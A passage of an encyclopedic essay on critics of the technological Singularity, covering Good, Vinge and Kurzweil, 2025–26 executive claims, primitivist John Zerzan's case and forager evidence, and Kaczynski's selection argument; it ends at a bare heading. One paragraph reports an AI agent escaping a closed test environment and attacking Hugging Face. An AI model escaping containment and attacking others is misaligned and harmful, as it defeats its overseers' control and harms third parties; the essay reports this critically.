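# Critics of the Singularity: primitivism, fear of catastrophe and the charge of secular rapture

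## What the Singularity thesis says, and the kinds of objection to it

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, outruns human foresight and control. Most people who hold the thesis expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. Mathematicians developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and a bestseller by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public in 2005. In 2025 and 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to apply the word to the present. The critics have little in common. Primitivists want to undo agriculture and industry, other critics expect the Singularity and fear it, sceptics doubt that it will happen, and a fourth group regards the idea as religion expressed in technical vocabulary. They also do not all attack the same claim, because the thesis has had several authors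 who disagreed with one another.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" in this sense is a second-hand account. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of computer science who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about how technology kept advancing faster, as if towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero.

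I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the war, supplied the machines in 1965, in an article titled *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument is short:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (Later writers say "superintelligence", meaning an intelligence far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.)
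2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

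An ultraintelligent machine would, almost by definition, be better at design than people. But an intelligence explosion would follow only if each gain in design skill produced enough further gain to keep the process going. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but did not defend this premise. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which nobody did. That error does little to weaken the argument, which doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

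Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "Singularity". *The coming technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described four routes to superhuman intelligence: a single computer, a large network together with its users, people joined very closely to computers, and people whose brains biologists had improved. Three of the four depended largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, so Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that period remain. If the Singularity was not going to happen, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that further improvement required.

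Vinge took the idea of a runaway process from Good but drew a darker conclusion. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, the models people use to think about the future stop working, so the Singularity is a limit on forecasting as well as an event.

Kurzweil is more confident about what follows the Singularity. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next. Better computers help engineers design better computers, the returns attract more investment, and when one technique reaches its limits another takes over. He concludes that progress, measured for example in computation per dollar, grows exponentially, and he plotted long series of data to support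 this. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he derived two dates from these trends. By 2029 a machine would match human intelligence and pass the Turing test, in which a judge holding a typed conversation cannot tell the machine from a person. The Singularity itself would come in 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

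Kurzweil also expected humans to take part in the Singularity and continue in another form, whereas Vinge foresaw the end of the human era. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Kurzweil expected people to transcend their biological bodies and brains by merging with computers, through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. This is a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death.

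### Three schools under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who had helped to found an AI research institute, distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity (Yudkowsky, 2007). LessWrong, an online forum that he later started, associates them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one. The last column of the table below adds an objection that would weaken that school's case in particular.

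| School | Core claim | Strong claim | An objection aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions | The curves are flattening, or depend on which data the forecaster picks |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than past change has done | Predicting such a mind would take equal intelligence, so nobody can foresee what follows | People can predict some things about a cleverer agent, such as that a chess program will beat them |
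| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so the rise runs away | Each further gain in intelligence costs more than the one before |

Evidence that computer chips have stopped improving at their old rate would undermine Kurzweil's dates but not Good's argument, which doesn't depend on any trend. An explosion could come after decades of stagnation, once somebody found the right design. If a critic showed instead that self-improving machines would soon hit diminishing returns, that would answer Good, but Kurzweil's forecast could still hold because human engineers and ordinary investment could keep the curves rising. The chess example, if it works, shows only that the future after superintelligence would be partly predictable, and that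 future could still be terrible.

Yudkowsky also observed that the core claims are compatible but the strong claims are not. Anyone who extends today's trends past the arrival of superhuman machines to describe the world in 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They also assume that progress will continue at a pace set by human engineers after faster minds have taken over, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. So a defender of the Singularity cannot consistently use all three strong claims, and a critic who refutes the easiest of them has not refuted the others.

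### The claim that it has already begun

In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, announced in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". The changes he went on to describe were undramatic. He said scientists were already using AI to do AI research faster, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors with little human help. He distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code autonomously. He expected wonders to become routine and the Singularity to happen "bit by bit", along a curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This view belongs to the accelerating-change school, and it is hard to reconcile with having passed an event horizon, because a smooth exponential curve has no special point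 to pass. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, made a similar complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, calling the post self-contradictory and saying that it never defines the term.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX, said in a podcast in January 2026 that the world had entered the Singularity. He described it as a point of no return, similar to an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). Musk uses the image of a black hole to mean that the change is irreversible, whereas Vinge's school uses it to mean that we cannot see what lies inside. These claims differ, because a change can be irreversible and still quite easy to foresee. A few weeks later, commenting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Musk spoke of "the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) quoted him as adding that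 humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, which would mean that nearly all of the growth on that scale is still to come.

Altman returned to the subject in July 2026, telling the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He spoke within days of an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) draws on an interview about the remark with Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who did not think the incident proved Altman right. The models had escaped, but they were pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson thought a Singularity would require machines that choose their own goals and can sustain themselves.

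By December Altman had moved the event back into the future, with humanity now "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He seems to have meant something stricter this time, close to Vinge's definition. He said that it is hard to have intuitions about models much smarter than people, that things people cannot understand may be harder to control, and that nobody should start full recursive self-improvement without limits on how fast and how far it may go. In eighteen months he had placed the Singularity in the past, the present and the future, probably because he used the word differently on each occasion.

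The most careful of the declarations came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. "The singularity is here," he told the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund on 17 October 2026. Clark (2026) published the lecture two days later in *Import AI 477*. He meant that AI systems drastically increase the pace of science and technology as a whole, so that humans find it hard to keep up. As evidence he cited AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. Researchers at Anthropic were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Clark quoted Vinge, but his own claim is milder, since an economist could accept that science is speeding up without discarding every existing model of the world. His claim also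 doesn't require Good's loop to have closed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Clark in May had put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. He evidently thinks the Singularity can begin before that happens.

Other executives used the term in their own ways. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors in August that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe described commercial signs to Kahn: new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year, and incorporations through one of its services had more than doubled. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in the "foothills". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the word and speaks instead of "the AI exponential".

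Whether these people are right depends on whose definition you use. By Clark's definition, the case is strong for mathematics. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unpublished model, addressing more than 370 outstanding problems, and that mathematicians expect to need months or even years to work through them. That is fairly literally a pace at which humans struggle to keep up. The case is weaker for biology and medicine, where experiments are slow and data limited, and where Altman himself grants that experts disagree about how much AI can help. By Good's definition, the event had not occurred by the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, although parts of the loop were emerging. Marcus, quoted in The Week's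 *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, objected that there is no age of abundance and that people could still switch the systems off if they wanted to, but both points are compatible with Clark's view.

### Factual, value and debunking objections

A factual objection is that the Singularity will not happen, or will not happen how or when its advocates forecast. Marcus, for example, says it will not come this decade.

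A value objection holds that the Singularity would be bad, or wrong to pursue, even if it is possible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, raised one when he accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence (quoted in Gilman, 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*).

A debunking objection holds that people believe the forecast for reasons unconnected with its truth. Marcus also gives an example of this when he says that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job. The best-known version calls the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds" and traces belief in it to religious hopes rather than commercial ones. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) comes close to a political version, in which technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and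 themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

Critics often mix the three kinds of objection, which can be separated by assuming the forecast is right and seeing whether any of the objection remains. Marcus's doubt about the date would disappear, but Coxon's complaint would remain, since it depends on the forecast being roughly right. The test is useful because value objections usually contain predictions of their own. "Superintelligent machines would kill us" is a factual claim about what the Singularity would bring, and someone who makes it is not denying that the Singularity is coming.

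The factual and value questions are independent, so a person can hold any of the four combinations of answers. A singularitarian, someone who expects the Singularity and wants to help bring it about safely, accepts both the forecast and the goal. Coxon accepts the forecast but condemns the pursuit. A doctor might long for an end to ageing but think the timetable is fantasy. A primitivist might expect industrial society to collapse before anyone builds a superintelligence, and hate the project anyway. Evidence on one question therefore does not settle the other. When an AI model proves a famous theorem, the forecast becomes more credible, which gives a critic like Coxon more reason for alarm. The forecast becomes less credible when a predicted date passes without incident, but that doesn't show whether the Singularity would have been good.

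A factual objection can undermine the critics' claims as well as the enthusiasts'. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, told Gilman that he believes in neither the heaven nor the hell that people expect from AI. If Kelly is right, both Kurzweil's hopes and Coxon's fears are unfounded.

Debunking objections bear only indirectly on whether the forecast is true, since a person can believe a true thing for a bad reason. But they can weaken testimony. Someone who thinks the Singularity has begun because Altman said so has reason to worry about his motives and his three different answers. Checking one of the 722 papers line by line removes the need to trust him about the mathematics.

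## The primitivist case against technology

John Zerzan, an anarchist writer and radio host in Eugene, Oregon, is the best-known living advocate of primitivism and of a return to life before agriculture. Unlike most critics of the Singularity, who start with computers, he starts with the adoption of farming about 10,000 years ago. He considers farming an error and the Singularity its latest stage. His case depends on people having had good lives before they farmed. He also has to address the fact that the planet fed a few million foragers and now has more than eight billion people.

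### Why Zerzan rejects technology as such

Zerzan's main charge is that technology alienates people from nature, from each other and from direct experience. He traces this alienation to division of labour, domestication and symbolic thought.

Zerzan judges tools by the division of labour they need. When a task requires specialists, everyone else depends on them, which he thinks gives them power. In a 2014 VICE interview, *The Anarcho-Primitivist Who Wants Us All to Give Up Technology*, he accepted tools that anybody can make and rejected those that require "a hierarchy of coordination and specialization". A lever passes this test, but a telephone doesn't because somebody has to mine and smelt the metal. Zerzan doubted that transhumanists would volunteer for that work.

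In Zerzan's view, domestication, the taming of plants and animals, made control a way of life. His essay collection *Why Hope?* (2015) lists what he thinks followed, including toil, organised violence, hierarchy and the objectification of women. He agrees with the ecologist Paul Shepard that cloning, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were already implicit in that first step.

The most speculative part of the theory concerns symbolic thought. Zerzan argues that time, number, art and language all put a representation between people and the world. In an essay whose opening appears in *John Zerzan*, the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate's archive of his work, he calls the beginning of time "the Fall". In *A Dialog on Primitivism*, Jarach, William and colleagues trace a sequence in which symbolic thought led to domestication, and domestication led to civilisation, which needs hierarchy. Zerzan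 admitted to VICE that he could not prove the part about language, since nobody knows when speech began. He liked the idea that people had once communicated without symbols, and when the interviewer compared this to the transhumanist Singularity, he agreed to call it "the original singularity".

The dates fit this theory poorly. People were making beads and engraving patterns tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and many societies with rich languages and art never took up farming. The foragers Zerzan praises all had language too. Symbolic thought may have been necessary for domestication, but it didn't make domestication inevitable.

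His argument against calling technology neutral is easier to defend. In *Against Technology*, a talk at Stanford University, Zerzan (1997) said that people who call technology a mere tool usually believe that it is good. They avoid having to show this by calling it neutral, because nobody examines the effects of something that supposedly has none of its own. Knabb (2001), in *The Poverty of Primitivism*, objected that if technology expresses the values of the society that makes it, as Zerzan holds, a free society should produce liberating technology. Zerzan could reply that any device requiring specialists will create hierarchy, even in a free society. That reply assumes that specialisation must lead to domination, which many anarchists deny. Andrew Flood, an Irish anarchist, points out that Bakunin and Kropotkin both thought a large society could organise itself without a state.

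Zerzan applies these ideas to the Singularity in "Faster! The Age of Acceleration", an essay in *Why Hope?*. He agrees with Kurzweil that change is speeding up, that computers are becoming exponentially more powerful, and that modern technology continues a very old process. Kurzweil considers that process progress, while Zerzan attributes it to division of labour and domestication. Zerzan says that as daily life accelerates, less and less happens to us, and he sees a Singularity as the completion of an error that began with the first farms.

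Zerzan thinks the Singularity would be bad, and he also doubts that it will happen. In the essay, he calls Kurzweil's hopes "deluded" and observes that artificial intelligence and nanotechnology had so far failed to keep up with their believers' fantasies.

### What he has said about artificial intelligence

In the 1997 talk Zerzan said that AI had not gone very far, though it played "a pretty good game of chess, I guess". Less than three weeks later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Zerzan was more interested in why some people had begun to talk about machines as if they were alive. He quoted Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Zerzan thought this was happening because people had become more like machines.

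Zerzan admitted that Turing probably had something else in mind, and Turing was in fact making a forecast about machines. Just before the sentence that Zerzan quoted, Turing predicted that within about fifty years computers would imitate people well enough to fool an average questioner in at least three out of ten five-minute conversations. But in an October 2023 newspaper column about ChatGPT, Zerzan and Artxmis (2023) wrote that Turing himself had predicted that people would become more machine-like, which Zerzan had earlier presented as his own reading.

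The column argues that chatbots do not think, because they only assemble answers from a vast store of data. It then questions whether symbolic culture is worth much if a machine can replicate it so easily. Unlike most critics' arguments, this second one becomes stronger as AI improves. If machines came to write great novels, a sceptic such as Marcus would have to retreat, whereas Zerzan could say this showed how little the novel was worth. But being easy to copy does not make something worthless. People still sing, for example, even though recorded music costs almost nothing.

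In *What is Society?*, Zerzan (2026) mentions AI only in passing. He cites a 1990s estimate that a new technology takes fifty or sixty years to spread through a society, and says that personal computers, smartphones and AI have cut that time in half. He doesn't repeat the complaint that AI lags behind its promises in either of these recent pieces. He ends *What is Society?* by praising the Lamp Club in New York and other Luddite groups, although most neo-Luddites want to give up far less than he does.

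### The debate with Zoltan Istvan

On 15 November 2014 Zerzan returned to Stanford to debate Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist novelist who was preparing to run for US president. The journalist Jamie Bartlett had contrasted the two men in the last chapter of his book *The Dark Net* and suggested that they meet. A student transhumanist society hosted the debate.

In a column published just before the debate, Istvan conceded to the primitivists that technology was changing human beings for the worse, and that anyone who wanted to remain human had good reason to object. But transhumanists, he wrote, did not want to remain human, and for them the world was getting much better. He also pointed to longer lives, less poverty and less hunger, and warned that slowing technology down would harm the most vulnerable people first.

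Fifth Estate's *Transhumanism vs. Primitivism* (2015) describes a debate between Zerzan and Istvan in which neither could question the other. It was written by an audience member who admired Zerzan's books, so it may not be entirely fair to Istvan. Zerzan called transhumanism "an unhealthy fantasy" and said that anthropologists now largely agree that foraging bands were peaceful, egalitarian and healthy. Istvan described primitive life as dirty and sickly, and at first claimed that technology was better for people's happiness and spirit. He later granted that the primitivists had the better case on happiness and community, but then denied that happiness mattered much, calling it "just a bunch of neurons firing", and said that future technology would overcome the problem.

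That was a large concession, since most people who defend technology think it makes lives better, partly by making people happier. Istvan could concede this and still defend technology because he puts avoiding death first. But his agreement is not evidence that foragers were happier, since he was no authority on forager life and had just described it as miserable.

### How well did foragers live?

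Zerzan told his Stanford audience in 1997 that research since the 1970s had overturned the old picture of prehistoric life as nasty and brutish. He said scholars now found leisure, sharing, sexual equality and good health, with "no evidence at all of organized violence". Some of these claims are well supported.

His argument about leisure relied on the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, whose *Stone Age Economics* (1972) called foragers "the original affluent society" because they wanted little and got it easily. Sahlins used records from two Aboriginal camps in northern Australia, covering a couple of weeks at most, in which adults spent four or five hours a day obtaining and preparing food. He also used Richard Lee's study of the !Kung in Botswana, who spent roughly fifteen hours a week obtaining food. When Lee later included toolmaking, cooking and other housework, the total rose to about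 42 hours a week, not counting childcare. That is still less than many people work today if cooking and cleaning are added to a forty-hour job.

A better test of whether farming increased work is to compare farmers and foragers who are otherwise similar. Mark Dyble and colleagues did this in 2019 with the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom had taken up farming. Those who mainly farmed worked about thirty hours a week outside the home, compared with about twenty for those who mainly foraged. Zerzan seems to be right that farming reduced people's leisure.

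The evidence on health supports him much less. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan, in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), compiled the best available records of births and deaths in small-scale societies. Among hunter-gatherers with little access to modern medicine, only 57% of children reached 15. Worldwide, about 96% now do. Of the hunter-gatherers who reached 15, 64% reached 45, and a person of 45 could expect to live about twenty more years. The most common age of death for adults was around 72. Thirty was therefore not old for a forager, contrary to common belief, but parents could expect to lose many of their children.

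Istvan reported something similar from a village he visited in Vanuatu, where people told him that little more than half of the children survived to adulthood. Villagers in that part of Vanuatu grow crops, however, so his example shows what life is like without medicine but is weak evidence about foraging.

Illness caused most of the deaths that Gurven and Kaplan examined. Zerzan claims in *On the Transition* that disease was "generally nonexistent" before civilisation, which can't be right. He has a point about some diseases, such as smallpox and measles, which need dense populations to keep circulating, and early farmers' skeletons often show poorer health than those of the foragers before them. But Knabb lists malaria, sleeping sickness and hookworm among the diseases that afflicted primitive peoples for thousands of years, and modern medicine can cure most cases of these. Farming probably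 made people sicker for a long time, and then sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics more than reversed the loss.

Anthropologists disagree most about violence, partly because they count different things. Lawrence Keeley's *War Before Civilization* (1996) argued that war killed a larger share of people in non-state societies than in modern ones, but many of his examples were farmers. Samuel Bowles (2009) studied foragers, using data from eight recent societies and fifteen archaeological sites, and estimated that war caused about 14% of deaths. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) included only mobile foraging bands, which probably resemble most of our ancestors more closely. They found 148 lethal incidents in the records of 21 societies. In more than half of the incidents, one person acted alone, and nearly half occurred in a single society, the Tiwi of Australia. They concluded that most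 of the killings were homicides rather than acts of war.

Fry and Söderberg counted incidents, not death rates, so their result shows that war was fairly rare in these bands, but not that the bands were safe. Lee collected accounts of 22 killings among the !Kung over several decades, or about 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the present American rate. Zerzan's stronger claim, that there is no evidence of organised violence before civilisation, is false. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, archaeologists found a cemetery more than 13,000 years old in which most of the skeletons had injuries, many from projectiles.

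Theodore Kaczynski, another enemy of technology, made one of the harshest attacks on the primitivist picture of hunter-gatherer life. A former mathematician who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society, he was serving a life sentence when he wrote "The Truth About Primitive Life" (2008), which also appears in his book *Technological Slavery*. He accused anarcho-primitivists of replacing the myth of progress with a myth of a lost paradise. He argued that they had understated how hard foragers worked, and gave examples of men who beat or dominated women, of violence within bands and of cruelty to animals. He still thought hunter-gatherers lived more satisfying lives than modern people, but he argued that a movement could not succeed if it relied on a false picture.

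Zerzan told VICE that Kaczynski was right that idealising prehistory does no good, but accused him of "fiddling with the sources". According to Zerzan, Kaczynski had cited one society's ban on gay sex as proof of intolerance, when the full passage described a ban on all sex during a ritual lasting a few days. If Zerzan has the passage right, the example doesn't show intolerance, but this doesn't affect the evidence on work, child deaths or killing, which comes from other researchers.

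Lawrence Jarach, an anarchist sympathetic to Zerzan, was more cautious in *A Dialog on Primitivism*. He warned that anthropologists may idealise the people they study, and asked whether primitivism would suffer if real foragers turned out to be poor models of a free society. He thought it probably would not, because people can learn from foragers without copying them. This answer preserves the primitivist criticism of modern life but removes much of the reason for returning to foraging.

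### Could eight billion people go back?

The population objection doesn't depend on any of this. Flood (2005), in *Is primitivism realistic?*, points out that farming produces far more food per acre than foraging. He estimates that hunting and gathering could support at most around 100 million people, which was about 2% of the world's population when he wrote and is little more than 1% now. Even if the true number is ten times higher, most people alive today would have nothing to eat. Returning to an earlier kind of farming wouldn't help much either, since the world had only about a billion people in 1800.

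Zerzan conceded to Jarach that "millions probably would die" if the whole system vanished in an instant, and said that the change would have to be gradual, after most people had decided they wanted it. The science and technology website io9 likewise reported that he hoped it would be voluntary. In the meantime, he suggests, people could grow their own food in small gardens, including in cities, and use permaculture, cultivation that tries to imitate natural ecosystems. He also argues that high population is a result of domestication and industry, so it would fall as people abandoned them.

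Gardens might feed a great many people, but gardening is a form of agriculture, which Zerzan says people must eventually overcome. The final step to foraging would still require a far smaller population. Flood replies that, whatever caused the population to reach its present size, those people now exist. If they stopped farming, many would starve within months. He adds that there is too little time for a gradual decline on Zerzan's own account, because Zerzan warned in a 2000 interview that within a few decades there would not be much left to fight for.

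Flood also thought that persuading people to have fewer children was hopeless, since China had failed to shrink its population even by compulsion. That argument is weaker now, because China's population has been falling since 2022, years after the government dropped its one-child rule, and birth rates have declined in most of the world. But the arithmetic still supports his conclusion. If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and going from eight billion people to 100 million would take more than six generations, or nearly two centuries. People have also chosen smaller families largely where they have schools, cities and modern contraception, all of which Zerzan wants to abolish.

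Jarach replied differently, arguing that a collapse would mainly hurt people in rich industrial countries, while those in poorer regions had the skills to survive. Some remote villages might well survive, but synthetic fertiliser helps feed about half of humanity, including hundreds of millions of people in Asia, who would also go hungry.

Knabb charges that primitivists imply in much of their writing that people should abolish most technology fairly soon, but that when somebody mentions the deaths this would cause, they say they only want to begin moving in that direction. The charge seems fair in Zerzan's case, since he wrote in *On the Transition* that "tearing up the concrete could begin immediately". He was more candid in a 2021 interview with Ishkah, *A Conversation with John Zerzan on Direct Action, School Shootings, Authenticity, Veganism*. Asked how the world would make the transition,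 he said that it was hard to answer and that it might not happen at all.

### The bet on collapse

Industrial society might also collapse on its own. Kirkpatrick Sale, an American neo-Luddite who had recently smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage, expected this to happen soon. In 1995 Kevin Kelly interviewed him for *Wired* and challenged him to name a date. Sale chose 2020, and Kelly bet him $1,000 that the world would not even be close to the disaster he described.

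Sale bet that three things would happen together: an economic collapse worse than the Depression of the 1930s, widespread conflict between rich and poor, and large-scale environmental disasters. William Patrick, an editor who had worked with both men, judged the bet. At the end of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, he ruled that Kelly had clearly won on the economy and that Sale had a good case on the environment, but he found the conflict between rich and poor harder to judge. Because Sale had predicted all three together, Patrick declared Kelly the winner, though he called the result a squeaker. Sale rejected the ruling and argued that events were moving toward what he had predicted.

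The bet is useful because few people who predict collapse or the Singularity agree in advance to a date and a judge. Its result can still be disputed, since "close to" disaster is a matter of degree. Sale lost on the timing and on the claim that the three crises would arrive together. His environmental worries did not go away when the date passed, and industrial collapse could still happen later.

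Zerzan had been more careful in *Why Hope?*, where he called the hope that civilisation would dismantle itself understandable but misplaced. He noted that new sources of natural gas might postpone the effects of declining oil for decades. Sale's failed prediction therefore does little to weaken Zerzan's case, because Zerzan thinks people will have to end civilisation themselves.

### Which parts of primitivism evidence can test

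Anthropologists and ecologists can test much of primitivism, including whether farming increased work, whether foragers' children survived and whether the Earth could support only roughly 100 million foragers. So far the evidence supports Zerzan on the first question and counts against him on the other two. His claim that specialisation always leads to domination is also partly factual, since a single large society with specialists but no domination would refute it.

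Zerzan's ranking of what matters is a value judgement. He told VICE that it makes no difference to a band of sixty people whether the Earth is round or flat, and that the famous photograph of the Earth from space was not worth the industry needed to take it. People who value knowledge for its own sake will disagree, and figures on working hours cannot settle the disagreement. The same is true of his preference for a small community over a long life. Istvan accepted that technology was making people less happy and still wanted more of it.

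The facts still limit what someone with primitivist values can recommend. A parent who shares Zerzan's longing for community may not accept a 43% chance that a child will die before 15, and foraging couldn't support most people alive today. But that doesn't mean the Singularity would be good. If machines arrived in 2045 and did everything Kurzweil promised, Zerzan could accept all of Kurzweil's facts and still think that people had lost what made their lives worth living.

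## Kaczynski's argument that competition defeats the promised future

Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who accused primitivists of believing in a lost paradise, taught at Berkeley before he resigned and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and wounded 23. He died in prison in 2023. His main argument against the Singularity was that states and companies look after people because they need them, and will stop when machines can do the work for less. Although he hated industrial society as much as Zerzan does, this argument does not depend on claims about prehistory. Researchers who reject his politics have since published similar arguments.

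In *The techies' wet-dreams*, Kaczynski (2016) aimed the argument at "techies", his term for people who treat speculative ideas about technology as near certainties and expect a utopia within decades. Kurzweil is his main example.

### The theory of self-propagating systems

The essay relies on a theory Kaczynski had already set out in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011). He defined a self-propagating system as anything that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, either by growing or by producing new systems that share some of its traits. Wolf packs, nations, companies and political parties are examples, and their members need not intend this result. The theory holds that the systems best suited to survive and spread tend to do so better than others, which Kaczynski admitted is a tautology.

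Kaczynski's next claim is substantive. He argued that, in the short term, selection favours systems that pursue their own advantage with little regard for later consequences. He imagined several small kingdoms at war in a forest. Those that clear the most land can feed the most people, so they defeat neighbours who spare the trees. Eventually the forest is gone and every kingdom collapses. Fast transport and communication now let such systems operate across the whole planet, and he expected a few very large ones to fight for power until they had destroyed the conditions that complex life needs.

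If that is right, nobody will be left to become immortal. In the later essay Kaczynski assumed, for the sake of argument, that industrial society would survive. He granted that three forms of immortality would become technically feasible within decades: preserving the living body, merging it with machines, and "uploading" a mind into a computer, though he seriously doubted the last. He complained that techies assume people will do whatever is desirable once it is feasible. He pointed out that it was already feasible to feed, house and protect everyone on Earth, yet this had not happened.

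### The argument step by step

1. Self-propagating systems compete, and selection favours those that do not sacrifice a competitive advantage for philanthropy.
2. In the long run, therefore, they take care of people only as far as this benefits them.
3. States and companies now support many people who are of no use to them, such as the very old and prisoners serving life sentences. They do so because they still need the majority, who feel compassion for these people and would resent a system that might one day throw them away too.
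4. Machines will come to make the technical decisions on which a system's survival depends better than people can. They also cost less to maintain, since people need food, housing, education, entertainment and sleep.
5. The majority will then be useless as well. Selection will favour systems that get rid of people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. Members of the elite with preserved bodies will go too.
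6. A human-machine hybrid will keep its human parts only until artificial ones offer better value. Love, compassion and the desire for freedom would make it less useful, so the system will remove them. Uploaded minds will have to change in the same way to be worth running.
7. These altered descendants will still compete with one another and with other machines. Most will lose, just as nearly all the species that ever lived have died out. If change keeps accelerating, as Kurzweil says, they will lose sooner.

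Kaczynski concluded that any particular techie had only a minute chance of living indefinitely, and that even the lifespans of 700 or 1,000 years that some hoped for were a fantasy.

Step 4 requires less of machines than Kurzweil's forecast does. They need not write music, hold a conversation or understand human nature, because those skills would be useless in a system without people. In a note, Kaczynski said he had "little doubt" that people could eventually build a machine with greater general intelligence than their own, given enough time and money. He was less sure about Kurzweil's date, and he doubted that the leading states and companies would ever need such a machine. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, much of it trying to build one, so his doubt about the need looks mistaken. But he said his argument worked whether or not anyone succeeded.

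Step 7 is weaker than the rest. Many species last for a million years or more, a lifespan that would satisfy most techies. Kaczynski answered that rapid change makes extinctions more frequent, though he admitted he had no explicit authority for this and was relying on common sense. Also, a person, unlike a species, can learn and move away from danger.

### "Technianity"

Kaczynski then asked why intelligent people believe in a future for which he saw no evidence. He decided that the belief was religious and named it "Technianity". It was not strictly a religion, he conceded, because techies had no uniform doctrine, but neither did the earliest Christians. He thought it already looked like a millenarian cult, one that expects an imminent and total transformation of the world to save a chosen group. He compared it with Christianity and Marxism item by item:

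| Element | Christianity | Marxism | Technianity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataclysm | Judgment Day | The Revolution | The Singularity |
| What follows | The Kingdom of God | The workers' paradise | A technological utopia |
| Chosen group | True believers | The proletariat | The techies |
| Eternal life | Yes | No | Yes |

The third row fits least well. A correspondent objected that the proletariat was not a minority, and Kaczynski had to answer that Marxists mainly meant industrial workers. Kurzweil expects the benefits of technology to reach nearly everyone. The first row fits Kaczynski's own forecast of collapse just as well.

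Kurzweil had said that he did not reach his views by looking for an alternative to ordinary faith. Kaczynski replied that St Paul was not looking for a new faith either. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that Kurzweil's views could still be religious. Kaczynski also noted that millenarian cults tend to appear in times of crisis, and suggested that techies believed in the Singularity to escape their own anxieties about technological society. He gave no evidence that any techie had such anxieties. Scholars of religion have compared belief in the Singularity with religion more carefully.

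The essay contains all three kinds of objection. The selection argument is factual, although Kaczynski doesn't deny that machines will transform the world. He denies that the techies will be there to enjoy it. Step 6 adds a value objection, because a being without love or compassion has arguably not survived in any sense worth wanting. He allowed that some techies might accept this, and Istvan, who did not want to remain human, might be one of them. The charge of Technianity is a debunking objection. It doesn't support the selection argument, which could be sound even if Kurzweil had reasoned impeccably.

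### Does natural selection work on states and companies?

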